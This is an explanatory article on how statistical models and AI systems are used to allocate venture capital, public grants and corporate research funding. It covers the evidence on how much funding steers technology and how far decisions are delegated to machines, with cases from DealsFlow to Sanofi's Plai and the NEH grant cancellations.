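# Algorithmic capital allocation and who steers the direction of technology

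## How does the allocation of money steer technology?

Algorithmic capital allocation is the use of statistical models and AI systems in deciding which companies and research projects receive money. The term covers any funding process in which a model's output affects who gets the money, whether the model finds candidates, ranks them, recommends one, makes the decision or releases the payment. Venture investors, grant agencies and large companies all use it to some extent. A new technology usually costs money for years before it earns any, so the people who supply that money have considerable influence over which technologies get developed.

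Economists distinguish the rate of technical progress, which is how fast technology advances overall, from its direction, which is what technologies people develop and in what order. Two countries could spend the same sum on energy research and advance about equally fast, one toward better gas turbines and the other toward better solar panels. Steering means deliberate human influence on the direction. A tax credit for research mostly affects the rate, since each firm still chooses its own projects and just pays less for them. A grant can in principle affect both, as Santoleri et al. point out, because a government can reserve it for a chosen area. Some theorists doubt that anyone can steer technology at all, but several researchers have tested the narrower claim that money changes what people build.

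### How a startup gets its money

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership, in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Most of it comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, which commit money to a fund and let the venture firm that manages it choose the investments. These firms are small. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms in the winter of 2015–16 for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, and found that the average firm had 14 employees, five of them senior investors.

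Three engineers with a design for a new battery must first come to an investment firm's attention, a step investors call sourcing. In the survey, 31% of completed deals came through the investors' professional networks, 20% from other investors and 8% from companies already in the portfolio. Firms sought out another 28% themselves. Only 10% came from founders who approached the firm directly, so connections would help the engineers. Another 2% came from quantitative sourcing, the survey's term for searching data for promising companies.

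Screening comes next and reduces a large pool of candidates to the few that get close study. The average firm considered about 101 companies for every deal it closed. It met the managers of 28, and its partners discussed ten. About five went on to due diligence, in which the firm calls references, studies the industry and compares the company with its peers. The firm offered terms to 1.7 companies for each deal it closed, because founders sometimes take a rival's offer. The largest cut came first, when 73 of the 101 companies dropped out before anyone from the firm had met their managers.

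Suppose the battery company gets through, and the firm pays $2 million for a fifth of it, which values the whole at $10 million. Two years later the company needs a factory, and new investors put in $10 million for a quarter of it, at a valuation of $40 million. Everyone else's holding shrinks by a quarter, leaving the first firm with 15%. If a carmaker then buys the company for $200 million, the firm receives $30 million. Many companies never get that far. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, traced investments by US venture firms and found that about 6% of funding rounds ended in a stock market listing and 25% in a sale. The companies behind another 36% were still running, and those behind the remaining 32% were presumed dead.

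Venture capital is one of several channels through which money steers technology. In American medical research in 2008, drug, biotechnology and device companies paid for 59% out of their own budgets, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, paid for 28%, according to figures that Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) cite in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. Stock markets work less directly. A high share price lets a listed company raise research money on easy terms, and it raises the price at which early investors can hope to sell. The channels also affect one another, as an investor's choice to back a three-person company can lead to a research budget of billions decades later. Jackson and Strebulaev cite an estimate that companies that once had venture backing account for 41% of the value of the US stock market and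 62% of listed companies' research spending.

### Does money change what people build?

To measure the effect of funding, a researcher needs to compare projects that were alike except that only some got the money. Funders try to pick good projects, and a good project might have gone ahead without them, so the success of funded projects doesn't by itself show that the money made a difference.

Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found such a comparison at the US Department of Energy, which gives grants to small firms through the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. That programme and a sister programme together receive 3.65% of the federal research budget, spread over 11 agencies (Cohen et al., 2026). Officials announce a competition on a narrow topic, such as solar-powered desalination, and about ten firms apply. Outside experts review the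 proposals, and the officials rank them without knowing how many will be funded. A separate office then decides that number, which averages 1.7. Firms that narrowly win are therefore much like firms that narrowly lose, so any later gap between them is probably due to the grant. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

A first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (2017), also reports that the grant roughly doubled the chance of getting venture capital. Howell's later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), found that the grant also increased firms' employment by about 19% and their patents, weighted by later citations, by about 250%.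 The second-stage grant of up to $1 million had much less effect per dollar.

Such a small grant probably matters because it pays for a prototype, and the prototype convinces investors. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes generators for ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 to test its design and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Investors may instead take the award as a sign that the firm is good, but this is less likely, because Howell found that officials' rankings did not predict success after accounting for which firms got the money. The officials had real influence over which firms went forward but, at least near the cutoff, showed no ability to tell which ones deserved to.

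This evidence concerns individual firms. Howell could not see which technologies the patents covered or say whether the grants increased total venture funding for energy startups. The link to the direction of technology comes from comparing fields. *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*, a summary from Howell's business school, NYU Stern, reports that the first grant helped most in areas such as hydropower, carbon capture and efficient buildings, and had no measurable effect in natural gas and coal. Because the same amount of money has more effect in some fields than in others, even a funder who spread it evenly would shift the mix of technologies being developed.

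Azoulay and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of funding on the direction of technology. Committees at the NIH score grant applications, and each institute must fund its applications in order of score until its budget runs out. By luck, some research areas have more applications just above the cutoff than just below it, and so receive extra money. They used this variation to compare areas, each defined by a disease, a scientific approach and a year. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies in that area, or about one patent for every two or three grants. But half of the patents that grew out of NIH money were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

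The way a funder allocates money also matters. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary by Howell for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes two kinds of Air Force competition. Firms that won contests on tightly specified topics did no better afterwards than firms that narrowly lost. Winning an open contest, where firms could propose whatever they thought the Air Force would need, raised the chances of military adoption and of venture funding. The summary also reports that when university researchers lost federal money and private funders partly replaced it, the researchers became about half as likely to found a high-tech startup and twice as likely to be listed as inventors on a patent, and they published less.

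### A few winners, and the people who pick them

New companies have a low chance of success and extremely uneven rewards, and Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) argue in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that nobody can know the chances until someone has invested. A venture investor can lose no more than the stake but can earn many times that amount. Suppose a hypothetical fund makes twenty investments of $1 million each. Twelve return nothing, six return $1 million each, one returns $5 million and one returns $60 million. The fund has more than tripled its money, but without the last company it would have got back $11 million on $19 million.

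In real venture portfolios, a few investments can produce most of the returns. At one firm that Kerr and colleagues studied, about 8% of investments produced about 55% of gross returns. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied a small Chicago firm. Its less successful companies, those that never raised $10 million, typically returned only what the firm had invested, but one of them sold for almost 70 times what the firm had paid.

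An investor who relies on rare, enormous successes looks for companies that could become enormous, which steers money away from even very useful technologies if their markets are dependable but middling. As early trials became cheaper, venture money also shifted toward ideas that investors can test quickly, as Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*.

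The profits are as uneven among investors as among companies. Jackson and Strebulaev collected the career histories of people at US venture firms from 1996 to 2025, matched them to their investments, and estimated what each stake was worth after later rounds had diluted it, much as in the battery example. Total net profits came to about $1.2 trillion in 2024 dollars. The top 1% of venture capitalists, about 120 people, accounted for 56.6% of that, and the top 5%, about 600 people, accounted for 90%.

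This influence is probably smaller than the profit figures suggest. Venture capitalists whose companies all failed also decided where money went, and with payoffs this lopsided, a few people would end up with most of the profit even if everyone chose at random. Investors who already had five successes made almost a fifth of the investments in the sample, which is a large share, but far below 57%.

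Luck does not seem to fully explain investors' success either. A deal by one of those seasoned investors was 6.7 percentage points more likely to succeed than a deal by someone with no successes, a difference equal to 47% of the average success rate. Reputation explains some of this difference. *Forbes* publishes a yearly list of the top 100 venture capitalists, and Jackson and Strebulaev compared people who barely made the list with people who barely missed it. Those who made it did better on new investments over the next few years, but the companies they already held did not improve. Jackson and Strebulaev conclude that fame mainly gets an investor into better deals.

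Even on the widest count, few people now have the influence over technology that some worry machines will take away. The dataset includes 16,425 people with at least one investment over three decades. About 16% are women, and 40% attended one of thirty undergraduate colleges.

### What it means to score a company

People scored companies before machines did. The Chicago firm considered 8,815 startups between 2015 and 2021, studied 366 closely and invested in 114. It scored each of the 366 on team, market, product and prospects for a later sale or funding round. The team score added up points for qualities such as the founders' experience in the industry and their passion for the business. Jang and Kaplan compared these scores with what happened later. The team score helped predict whether a company would raise its first $1 million of venture money, but not whether it would raise more than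 $10 million. The market and product scores were better predictors of that. Anyone who scores companies this way has to decide how much each score should count, and can easily get this wrong.

A predictive model's weights come from past cases. Its builders start with a table of several thousand old startups. For each one, the table lists facts known at the time, such as the industry, the founders' previous jobs and the money raised so far, along with how the company turned out. A program adjusts the weight on each fact until the model's outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Given a new company, the model then produces a number, such as a 12% chance of raising $10 million within five years, based on how companies with similar entries in the table fared. People still choose which facts to include and what counts as success. Because real profits take a decade to arrive,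 builders may well use later fundraising as the measure of success, in which case the model's predictions partly reflect what other investors like.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text, then trained further to follow instructions. An investor can give it the engineers' slides and ask for a critique or a mark out of ten, without supplying a table of old startups. Its answer draws on patterns in everything it was trained on, including a great deal of writing about startups, and there is no list of weights for the investor to inspect. Language models are also useful for extracting data from documents. Jackson and Strebulaev used one to collect biographies from archived websites, and it covered about as much as the assistants who did the same job by hand. An investor can combine the two kinds of model, using a language model to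 fill in the table and a predictive model to do the scoring.

A score affects who gets money only when people attach a rule or habit to it. At the NIH, people write the scores and funding follows in order. A venture partner might let a model rank the companies in the inbox and read only the top twenty, or might use its score to settle an existing disagreement among the partners. These practices involve very different amounts of delegation. According to the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, many small delegations like these could add up to a loss of human influence over society. The question is how using such scores to guide money changes which technologies people build and how much anyone still steers that choice.

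## How much of a venture investment decision do machines make?

A venture firm can use a model only to find companies, or it can let the model commit the firm's money. A firm that calls itself AI-driven could be doing either, or something in between. The table lists five degrees of delegation, each leaving less to people than the one above it.

| Degree | What the model does | What people still do |
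|---|---|---|
| Finding | Picks up signs of a new company, such as a registration or a burst of hiring | Choose which companies to look at |
| Ranking | Scores the companies and puts them in order | Study those near the top |
| Recommending | Assesses a company and advises for or against investing | Accept or reject the advice |
| Deciding | Settles whether the firm invests | Sign the contracts and send the money |
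| Paying | Releases the money as well | Set the system up, and switch it off if they want to |

These degrees describe how a firm comes to invest, but a model can play a larger part in rejections. Suppose the three engineers with the battery design apply to a firm whose staff read only the fifty applications its model ranks highest. If the engineers come 51st, the model has in effect rejected them, because no person will read their proposal. Most of the firm's rejections happen this way, even though people decide on every investment.

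### From VITAL to DealsFlow

Investors have made large claims about their models for more than a decade. Around 2010, Correlation Ventures, a Californian firm, began choosing investments largely with a statistical model built on records of past venture deals. It joins funding rounds that another investor leads, and promises founders an answer within two weeks. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm, announced that it had given a program called VITAL a vote on its board. Software can't be a company director under Hong Kong law, and the firm later described a more modest arrangement. Its human directors had agreed not to back a company without VITAL's support, which gave the program a veto but not the power to approve an investment alone.

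SignalFire, a San Francisco firm founded in 2013, and the Swedish investment group EQT, which started its Motherbrain system in 2016, used software at the start of the process, to find potential investments. Their systems track very large numbers of companies and rank them for staff to contact. Both firms credit these systems with finding companies that they went on to fund. Nearly all of this history comes from the firms themselves, which benefit from telling founders and limited partners that their software can spot winners.

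More recent announcements need the same caution. In October 2025 DVC, another San Francisco firm, launched a $75 million fund and announced that it had replaced its analysts with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to the Investing.com article *DVC replaces analysts with AI and LPs, launches $75M Series A/B fund* (2025), the agents automate sourcing, due diligence and portfolio monitoring. But much of the analysts' work seems to have gone to other people. DVC relies on its 170 limited partners, who include founders and executives at large technology companies, to find deals and help the startups in return for a share of the profits. It also added a partner to find deals. The article relays DVC's own account and gives no example of an agent choosing an investment.

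Agent Fund, which makes investments of $50,000 to $200,000, calls itself semi-autonomous. In its launch press release, *Semi-Autonomous Venture Capital Fund Identifies and Supports Innovation in AI Tools* (2025), the fund promises to use AI in every part of its business, including choosing whom to back. Yohei Nakajima, one of the fund's three leaders, says in the release that people will still make the key decisions, so the AI's role sounds like recommending investments.

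DealsFlow is much better documented, because its developers have published its rules and some of its error rates. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system that Sapphire Capital Partners, a British early-stage fund manager, uses to sort applications. A language model reads a startup's slides, company records and web search results, then gives the startup a mark out of 100 in each of six categories. Ordinary code averages the marks, giving the most weight to the one for the founders. Four of the categories, including market and finances, are factual, and an early-stage company can't get more than 78 in any of them without supporting evidence from an outside source. A second call to the same language model then looks for contradictions, and can take up to 20 points off a mark but can't add any.

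Suppose the language model gives the battery company 80 for its vision, 85 for its founders and 90 in each factual category, and finds no outside evidence for any of it. The weighted average would be 88, but the cap lowers this to 80. If the second check takes ten points off the founders' mark, the company's final score is 78.

DealsFlow can automatically reject applications that fall below a threshold Sapphire sets, but it cannot approve any. An investment requires a person to act at a committee stage that nobody can remove, and anyone who overrides the system's recommendation has to give a written reason. In a trial on 20 applications, the analysts' time per application fell from 44.7 minutes to 18.9, including checking and corrections. Two reviewers found that the sources fully supported 84% of the 240 claims they checked, but 70% of the reports needed at least one correction. Two of the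 paper's four authors work at Sapphire, so these results aren't independent, although a firm that only wanted publicity would probably have left out the 70% figure. The error rate matters most for automatic rejections, which may go out before anyone corrects the report.

### Who has the final say

The best outside evidence is a University of Oxford study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 30 people at venture firms between May and December 2025, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They looked for firms that make substantial use of AI, and spoke to partners, investment staff and the people who build the systems. Nineteen interviewees worked in Europe and nine in North America. All are anonymous, so readers can't check individual statements, but the interviewees also had much less reason to boast.

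This sample does not represent the industry, and Hellmann and colleagues do not claim that it does. It is biased toward the firms that have gone furthest with AI, so if people still make the final decision at those firms, they very probably make it at others too.

People make the investment decision at almost all of these firms, where the investment committee, which has the formal power to invest, consists only of people. AI does most of its work before the committee decides. Software monitors company registers, job advertisements, web traffic and product launches for signs of a promising startup. One firm's system takes in about a thousand startups a week and forwards a few dozen. Most of the data-driven firms score and rank companies, with explicit cut-offs for which ones a person will look at, and one firm estimates that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention.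 During due diligence, language models turn slides, contracts and call transcripts into searchable files and draft parts of the investment memo. Some firms also have a model criticise the memo before the committee sees it.

At some of these firms, models already make most of the rejections. This is a smaller change than it may seem, because venture firms were already rejecting most companies before meeting their managers, and many of those thousand startups a week would never have come to the firm's attention without the software. The partners' real control over the final choice depends on how much they can still see of what the model left out.

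Hellmann and colleagues give several reasons why people still make the decision. One is that limited partners require a human sign-off before a fund commits their money. Interviewees said these investors trust the firm's partners, not a model, and expect someone to explain a decision and answer for it. This evidence is second-hand, since all the interviewees worked at venture firms, and the paper quotes no contract. In some regulated settings, firms must also document that a person approved the investment. But the law does not generally seem to be the obstacle. Tang and Carson note that Britain's financial regulator has no rules specific to AI and relies on general ones about record-keeping and the responsibility of senior managers. If the main barrier is what limited partners will accept, it could weaken as they get used to the technology.

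Another reason is technical. Several firms had considered giving a model a non-binding vote on their committee but worried it was too agreeable or too fragile to offer an independent opinion. The interviews ended a year ago, and better models may remove that problem.

Hellmann and colleagues expect the human role to last. They argue that AI can't form real conviction about a company, and can't have gut feelings because it isn't sentient. This isn't very persuasive as a forecast of what firms will do, because a model doesn't have to feel anything to predict which companies will succeed. If its predictions were clearly better, limited partners might not care much about conviction. The argument is stronger on responsibility, since a partner, unlike a model, loses reputation by backing a company that fails.

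### How many firms use these tools?

Published figures for AI adoption range from 5% to 86%, mostly because they measure different things. The best recent figure comes from payments, which are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. *Fund Managers Are the New Founders* (Retterath, 2026) reports an analysis by Carta, a company that keeps the accounts of many American investment funds. In the twelve months to the third quarter of 2026, 57.7% of the fund managers in Carta's ledgers paid Anthropic or OpenAI. Among venture managers with at least $250,000 in yearly expenses, about 65% paid Anthropic and 66% paid OpenAI. About three quarters of the firms that paid for Anthropic's Claude spent more on it in the third quarter than in the first.

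A payment does not show what a firm does with the tool. A firm where one partner uses a chatbot to tidy emails counts the same as a firm that uses AI to rank every startup in Europe. A firm that uses only Google's models isn't counted at all.

Hiring is a stricter measure. Only 5% of venture firms, and 20% of those with more than ten people, employ a software engineer, data engineer or data scientist, according to *Data in VC, Part 1*, an undated blog post by a data scientist at the venture firm F-Prime. The post gives no source for either number. Staff numbers are also becoming less reliable as a measure, because investors can now use a language model to build simple tools without an engineer.

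Retterath, a partner at the venture firm Earlybird, tracks the most committed firms in a yearly survey. Affinity's *Understanding the data-driven VC landscape* reports that the 2025 edition counted 235 data-driven firms among more than 300 participants. Vestberry, a software company that partnered on the latest edition, says in its summary, *Data Driven VC Landscape 2026* (2026), that the number of data-driven firms has more than doubled since 2023. But that edition is also the first to include firms without engineers. According to Vestberry, 58% of the firms counted have their own engineering teams, so if the total had exactly doubled, the number of firms with engineers would have grown by only about 16% in three years.

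Retterath's 235 firms would also make up only about 2% of the 9,999 active investors that CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026) counts worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. Even these firms report only moderate use of AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, the firms in the 2026 survey averaged 3.4 for AI in sourcing, screening and due diligence, and 1.8 in legal work. Specter, a seller of startup data, reports that 94% of respondents to the 2025 survey expected to keep people involved in the process.

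The highest figure comes from Juniper Square's *From promise to proof* (2025), in which 86% of venture partners were using AI or trying it out. Juniper Square sells software to fund managers, and its figure includes partners who were only experimenting. Affinity, which also sells software to investors, asked more specifically about investment decisions. The share of investors it surveyed who use AI for them rose from 13% to 28%, according to Atanasova's *EIC Fund's Philipp Spenger on the Future of VC* (2026). That use could be anything from reading a summary to following a score, and the Oxford interviews suggest that it is usually closer to reading a summary. Many investors also still seem to lack tools for scoring startups and supporting decisions, which were among the gaps identified in EWVC's *What's Inside Every VC's Tech Stack*, a survey of more than 250 investment professionals.

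### The 75% forecast

A widely repeated forecast held that AI would inform 75% of venture capital decisions by 2025. It comes from a March 2021 press release in which Gartner (2021), a technology research and advisory company, predicted that AI and data analytics would inform more than 75% of "executive reviews" by venture and other early-stage investors. The release doesn't explain how Gartner reached this figure, and refers readers to a longer report for Gartner's clients. VentureBeat reported the prediction under a stronger headline, that 75% of venture capitalists would use AI to make investment decisions, but kept Gartner's wording in the article.

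Nobody seems to have checked whether the forecast came true. Gartner's *AI Gatekeepers Will Make or Break Tech CEO Invest Pitch Opportunities* (August 2025) covers how investors use AI to review startups' slides. Its public summary states that AI is now part of how investors evaluate startups, but gives no percentage and doesn't mention the forecast.

The forecast would be hard to check in any case, because it included data analytics and set no minimum for what counts as informing a review. A partner who looks up a startup's past funding in a commercial database has arguably used data analytics to inform a review. If that counts, the forecast may already have been true in 2021. It was probably wrong as VentureBeat read it, since even in 2026 only 28% of the investors in Affinity's survey said they used AI for investment decisions.

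### Funds in which a model commits the money

Hellmann and colleagues found two firms where a model has formal power over investments. Both are small by the study's measure, with less than $500 million. At one, the investment committee consists of two partners and a model. The partners take up a deal only if the model's signal is positive, so the model can stop an investment but can't make one alone. Deep Knowledge Ventures described much the same arrangement for VITAL.

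The other firm has no conventional investment committee and invests when several of its models agree. It is the clearest known case of a venture firm that lets models decide, but it depends heavily on people outside the firm. The firm never leads a funding round and joins only on predefined terms. It considers direct assessments of founders too noisy, so it looks at how well the founders' earlier investors have done. Its models therefore largely choose which human investors to follow. It is unclear from the study whether a person still signs the papers and releases the money.

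The last degree, paying, is hard to automate in ordinary venture capital because it involves contracts and bank transfers. Cryptocurrency removes that difficulty, because a program on a blockchain can hold funds and send them without a bank. In 2016 a fund called The DAO raised about $150 million, but a hacker drained much of it before it had backed any projects. Its code was meant to pay out money automatically to projects that people had chosen by voting, so automatic payment doesn't imply that a model makes the decision.

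The best-known attempt to combine the two is ai16z, a fund that the programmer Shaw Walters launched in October 2024. Its nominal manager was a software agent modelled on the investor Marc Andreessen. The fund initially raised less than $100,000. Traders later valued its token at more than $2 billion, but the agent did not have that money to invest. The fund mostly held other crypto tokens, so it paid for little new technology. It is also unclear how much the agent did alone, because a blockchain publicly records each payment but not whether a program or a person chose it.

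All of these funds are tiny compared with the market. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that venture investors worldwide put $698 billion into companies in the first nine months of 2026. A firm that invested its entire $500 million in those months would have supplied less than 0.1% of that total. DVC's whole $75 million fund, in which people probably still make the decisions, equals about 0.01%. Dollar shares may understate the influence of small funds, since the first small sum can help a startup more than a larger one later, as Howell found with energy grants. Even so, models that invest without a person's agreement currently have almost no direct effect on which startups get money.

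Stock markets automated much earlier and further than venture capital. By most estimates, firms that trade at high speed by computer account for around half of all trading in American shares, and no person approves the individual trades. But most of this trading is in shares that already exist. When a program buys a thousand shares in a battery maker from a pension fund, the money goes to the pension fund, and the trade affects the battery maker only through its share price. A venture investment goes straight to the company, which spends it on engineers and prototypes.

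## Do machines help choose public grants and corporate research?

Venture capital pays for only part of the research behind new technology, and public grants and companies' own budgets pay for much of the rest. Some public funders forbid their reviewers to use AI, and others have tested it, but not in real award decisions. At least one large drug company already consults a model when it decides which drugs to keep developing.

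### What funders allow

In June 2023 the NIH prohibited the scientists who peer review its applications from using language models and other generative AI in their reviews. The notice, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), clarifies older confidentiality rules. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished proposal into an online chatbot gives it to another company, and the NIH can't control what happens to it next. The Australian Research Council banned generative AI from peer review two weeks later, after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written, according to Library Learning Space.

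The NIH has since restricted applicants' use of AI as well. Emory University's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* explains that since September 2025 the agency has refused to consider applications that AI substantially developed. The agency also limits how many applications one lead researcher can submit in a year, partly to reduce the strain on its staff. Heavy workloads are also the main reason some funders want AI to help review applications.

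A ban on reviewers using AI may not stop a funder from running its own model. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, uses an algorithm in its main biomedical programme, which gives grants of up to €1 million over three years. Before expert review, the algorithm flags proposals that seem immature, for a person to consider removing. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot. In the 2025 round, the algorithm flagged 122 of 714 applications, about one in six, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Two people check whether these rejections are fair, according to the news site Science|Business.

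The foundation trained its model on successful applications from earlier years, so a proposal could get a low mark because it is weak or because it is unlike anything the foundation has funded before. The two human checkers are meant to catch the second kind, and their success depends heavily on how much time they spend on each of the 122 proposals.

### Spain's shadow experiment

Spain's public innovation agency, CDTI, has published a much more detailed test. Its Neotec programme gives grants to young technology firms, and the 2025 call awarded €40 million to 130 of them. CDTI's assessors know the technology well but find it hard to judge a project's social impact, one of the criteria. The agency and the Innovation Growth Lab, which helps governments run experiments in innovation policy, wanted to know whether AI could help.

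The law prevented the team from randomising real awards, so they ran what they called a shadow experiment, described by Apolitical, a network for public servants. Assessors began the extra evaluations only after CDTI had settled the 2025 awards, so the AI did not affect which firms won grants.

CDTI's *Shadow Experiment Neotec* (2026) reports the results of the experiment, in which 116 participants reviewed 348 proposals between them. The participants were 34 CDTI staff who had assessed Neotec applications before, 52 volunteers from elsewhere in the agency and 30 outside experts in social impact. For 279 projects that CDTI had funded in 2021–2023, the researchers also had the firms' answers to an end-of-project survey, which gave a rough record of the projects' social impact.

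The AI system first used a predictive language model to score the social impact of each business plan from anonymised sections, with the survey results as its reference. Google's Gemini then treated that score as correct and searched the proposal for evidence to justify it. Assessors gave their own score, read Gemini's text, and could then change their score.

To measure accuracy, the researchers ranked the projects by the assessors' scores and again by the survey results, then compared the two rankings on a scale from 0 (one is the reverse of the other) to 100 (they match exactly). All three groups of assessors scored between 37 and 39. CDTI calls this a limited ability to predict, but it is only slightly better than chance. Putting the projects in random order would score about 33 on average, because a random ranking is on average two thirds as far from the survey ranking as a reversed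 one.

The outside experts were only as accurate as CDTI's own staff. The assessors may still have disagreed about particular projects, and CDTI notes that people can score the same project very differently depending on which kind of social impact they care about.

The AI's scores were slightly more accurate than the assessors', but the comparison favoured the AI. Its builders had used the survey results as a reference, while the assessors applied the criteria in the call for proposals, which didn't quite match the survey's questions. The survey is also a poor measure of impact, because firms reported on themselves. And every project in it had already won a grant, so we can't tell from this test whether the assessors or the AI could distinguish a good proposal from a hopeless one. The safest conclusion is that neither predicted social impact well.

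After seeing Gemini's text, assessors kept their original score in about 80% of cases, and the experienced Neotec staff changed only 8% of theirs. About nine in ten changes were toward the AI's score. The revised scores of the volunteers and outside experts were slightly more accurate, at 41 or 42 on the same scale.

The wording of the text influenced outside experts more than it should have. The researchers randomly assigned assessors to see either a neutral or a persuasive summary of the same evidence. The outside experts changed 12% of their scores after a neutral summary and 33% after a persuasive one, while the format made almost no difference to the experienced staff. A funder that adopted such a system would therefore control how much the model influences outside experts by choosing how confident the text sounds.

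CDTI concludes that its assessors kept critical control. They changed 25% of scores when the AI was closer to the survey result than they were, and 16% when it was further away. This is some evidence of good judgement, but they still changed scores fairly often when the AI was wrong. CDTI also suggests that staff stick to their scores because the agency makes revising them feel burdensome. This may be true, but the AI's advice was only slightly better than chance, so ignoring it wasn't much of a mistake.

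### Agreement with past decisions

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* is more optimistic. The organisation funds research on social problems and receives more than 70 short proposals a year. Generalist reviewers cut these to about 15, which subject experts then study.

For its trial, the organisation built a group of AI agents that researched the background to each proposal and then compared proposals two at a time. After more than a thousand comparisons, it ranked the proposals from the wins and losses with a formula that chess federations use to rate players. The trial took two days and cost about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process.

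In a back-test on more than 200 applications from four years, the AI was about as good as the human reviewers at picking out the proposals that Stanford Impact Labs eventually funded. But this measures agreement with the organisation's past decisions, which may have been wrong. The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because the proposals they cut had little chance of funding. It may also favour the AI, because the agents could have found traces of funded projects, such as web pages and published papers, while researching the background, unless their searches stopped at the date of the application.

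In its 2025–26 round, Stanford Impact Labs showed AI reports to its decision-makers before they finished the shortlist. It found that the reports informed some close decisions and later helped staff choose expert reviewers. The AI's shortlist differed slightly from the human one, and the differences may affect some fields or research methods more than others. The organisation can't yet tell whether that is bias or better judgement, and people still review every proposal. Stanford Impact Labs and MIT Solve, which supports social ventures, are among the few funders to publish such a test.

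### ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

In 2025 American officials used ChatGPT on grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and archives, had already awarded. The case has little direct connection with technology, but a lawsuit produced emails and sworn testimony that show how officials used a model's output in a funding decision.

The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) describes how Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh looked for grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Both worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Fox gave ChatGPT brief descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked whether each project related "at all to DEI". He then combined its answers with ratings by staff at the National Endowment for the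 Humanities (NEH) in lists that marked each grant yes or no, with a short reason.

Many of the reasons were poor. ChatGPT's output linked one project, which would digitise old books with movable flaps, to DEI because it would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fortune (2026) reports that the cuts also hit a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and air-conditioning system.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the lists without knowing that ChatGPT had produced the reasons. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency's official system.

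ChatGPT probably did not change many of the outcomes. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden, which left little for a model to select. Its staff also chose grants by keyword search and by whether they dated from the previous administration. ChatGPT's main contribution was probably to write a reason for each cancellation faster than people could have.

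On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them, according to PBS News. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a summary by the law firm Feldesman, reports that she also barred the government from redirecting the money, which totaled more than $100 million. It was unclear at the time whether the government would appeal.

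The ruling establishes that officials can't escape responsibility for a decision by blaming the model they used. It does not forbid agencies to use AI in reviewing grants. The same cancellations would presumably also have been unlawful if Fox had written every label himself.

### Sanofi's committee

Companies can use a model in their research decisions without a public rule or a published trial. A drug company repeatedly decides whether to move a drug to the next, more expensive stage of testing. Paul Hudson, then chief executive of the French company Sanofi, wrote in Fortune (2026) that its committee meetings on these decisions begin with an AI agent's assessment of whether the drug should advance.

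Sanofi's *AI Across the R&D Value Chain* (2026) describes Plai, a system the company developed with Aily Labs. Plai draws on more than a billion pieces of company data to estimate a drug's research costs, how quickly a trial will enroll patients, and the chance of success. It also recommends which drugs to accelerate and which to halt, taking into account how badly patients need a treatment, how likely the drug is to work, and how much competition it would face.

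The drug most likely to succeed may not be the one patients need most. A company might have to choose between a drug with a 60% chance of success, for a skin condition that already has several good treatments, and one with a 15% chance, for a disease that has none. Which drug ranks higher depends on how much weight the company gives to need. People choose that weight or accept the one built into the software, and it affects which medicines get developed at least as much as the accuracy of the forecasts does.

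Sanofi says that people are always in the loop, and the committee still makes the decision. The company names no drug that the committee halted on Plai's advice and gives no figure for how often the committee follows that advice. Neotec's assessors committed to a score before they saw the AI's assessment, whereas Sanofi's committee starts with Plai's. This difference may matter because people who hear a number first tend to stay close to it.

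Hudson has since left Sanofi, GeneOnline reports. He told McKinsey Quarterly that when Sanofi developed a forecasting algorithm with a partner, it wanted every company to be able to use it. If competitors relied on the same forecasts, they would probably give up on some of the same drugs.

### What it means for Claude to lead research

The AI company Anthropic has gone further by having its model Claude lead some of its research. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. The estimate, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

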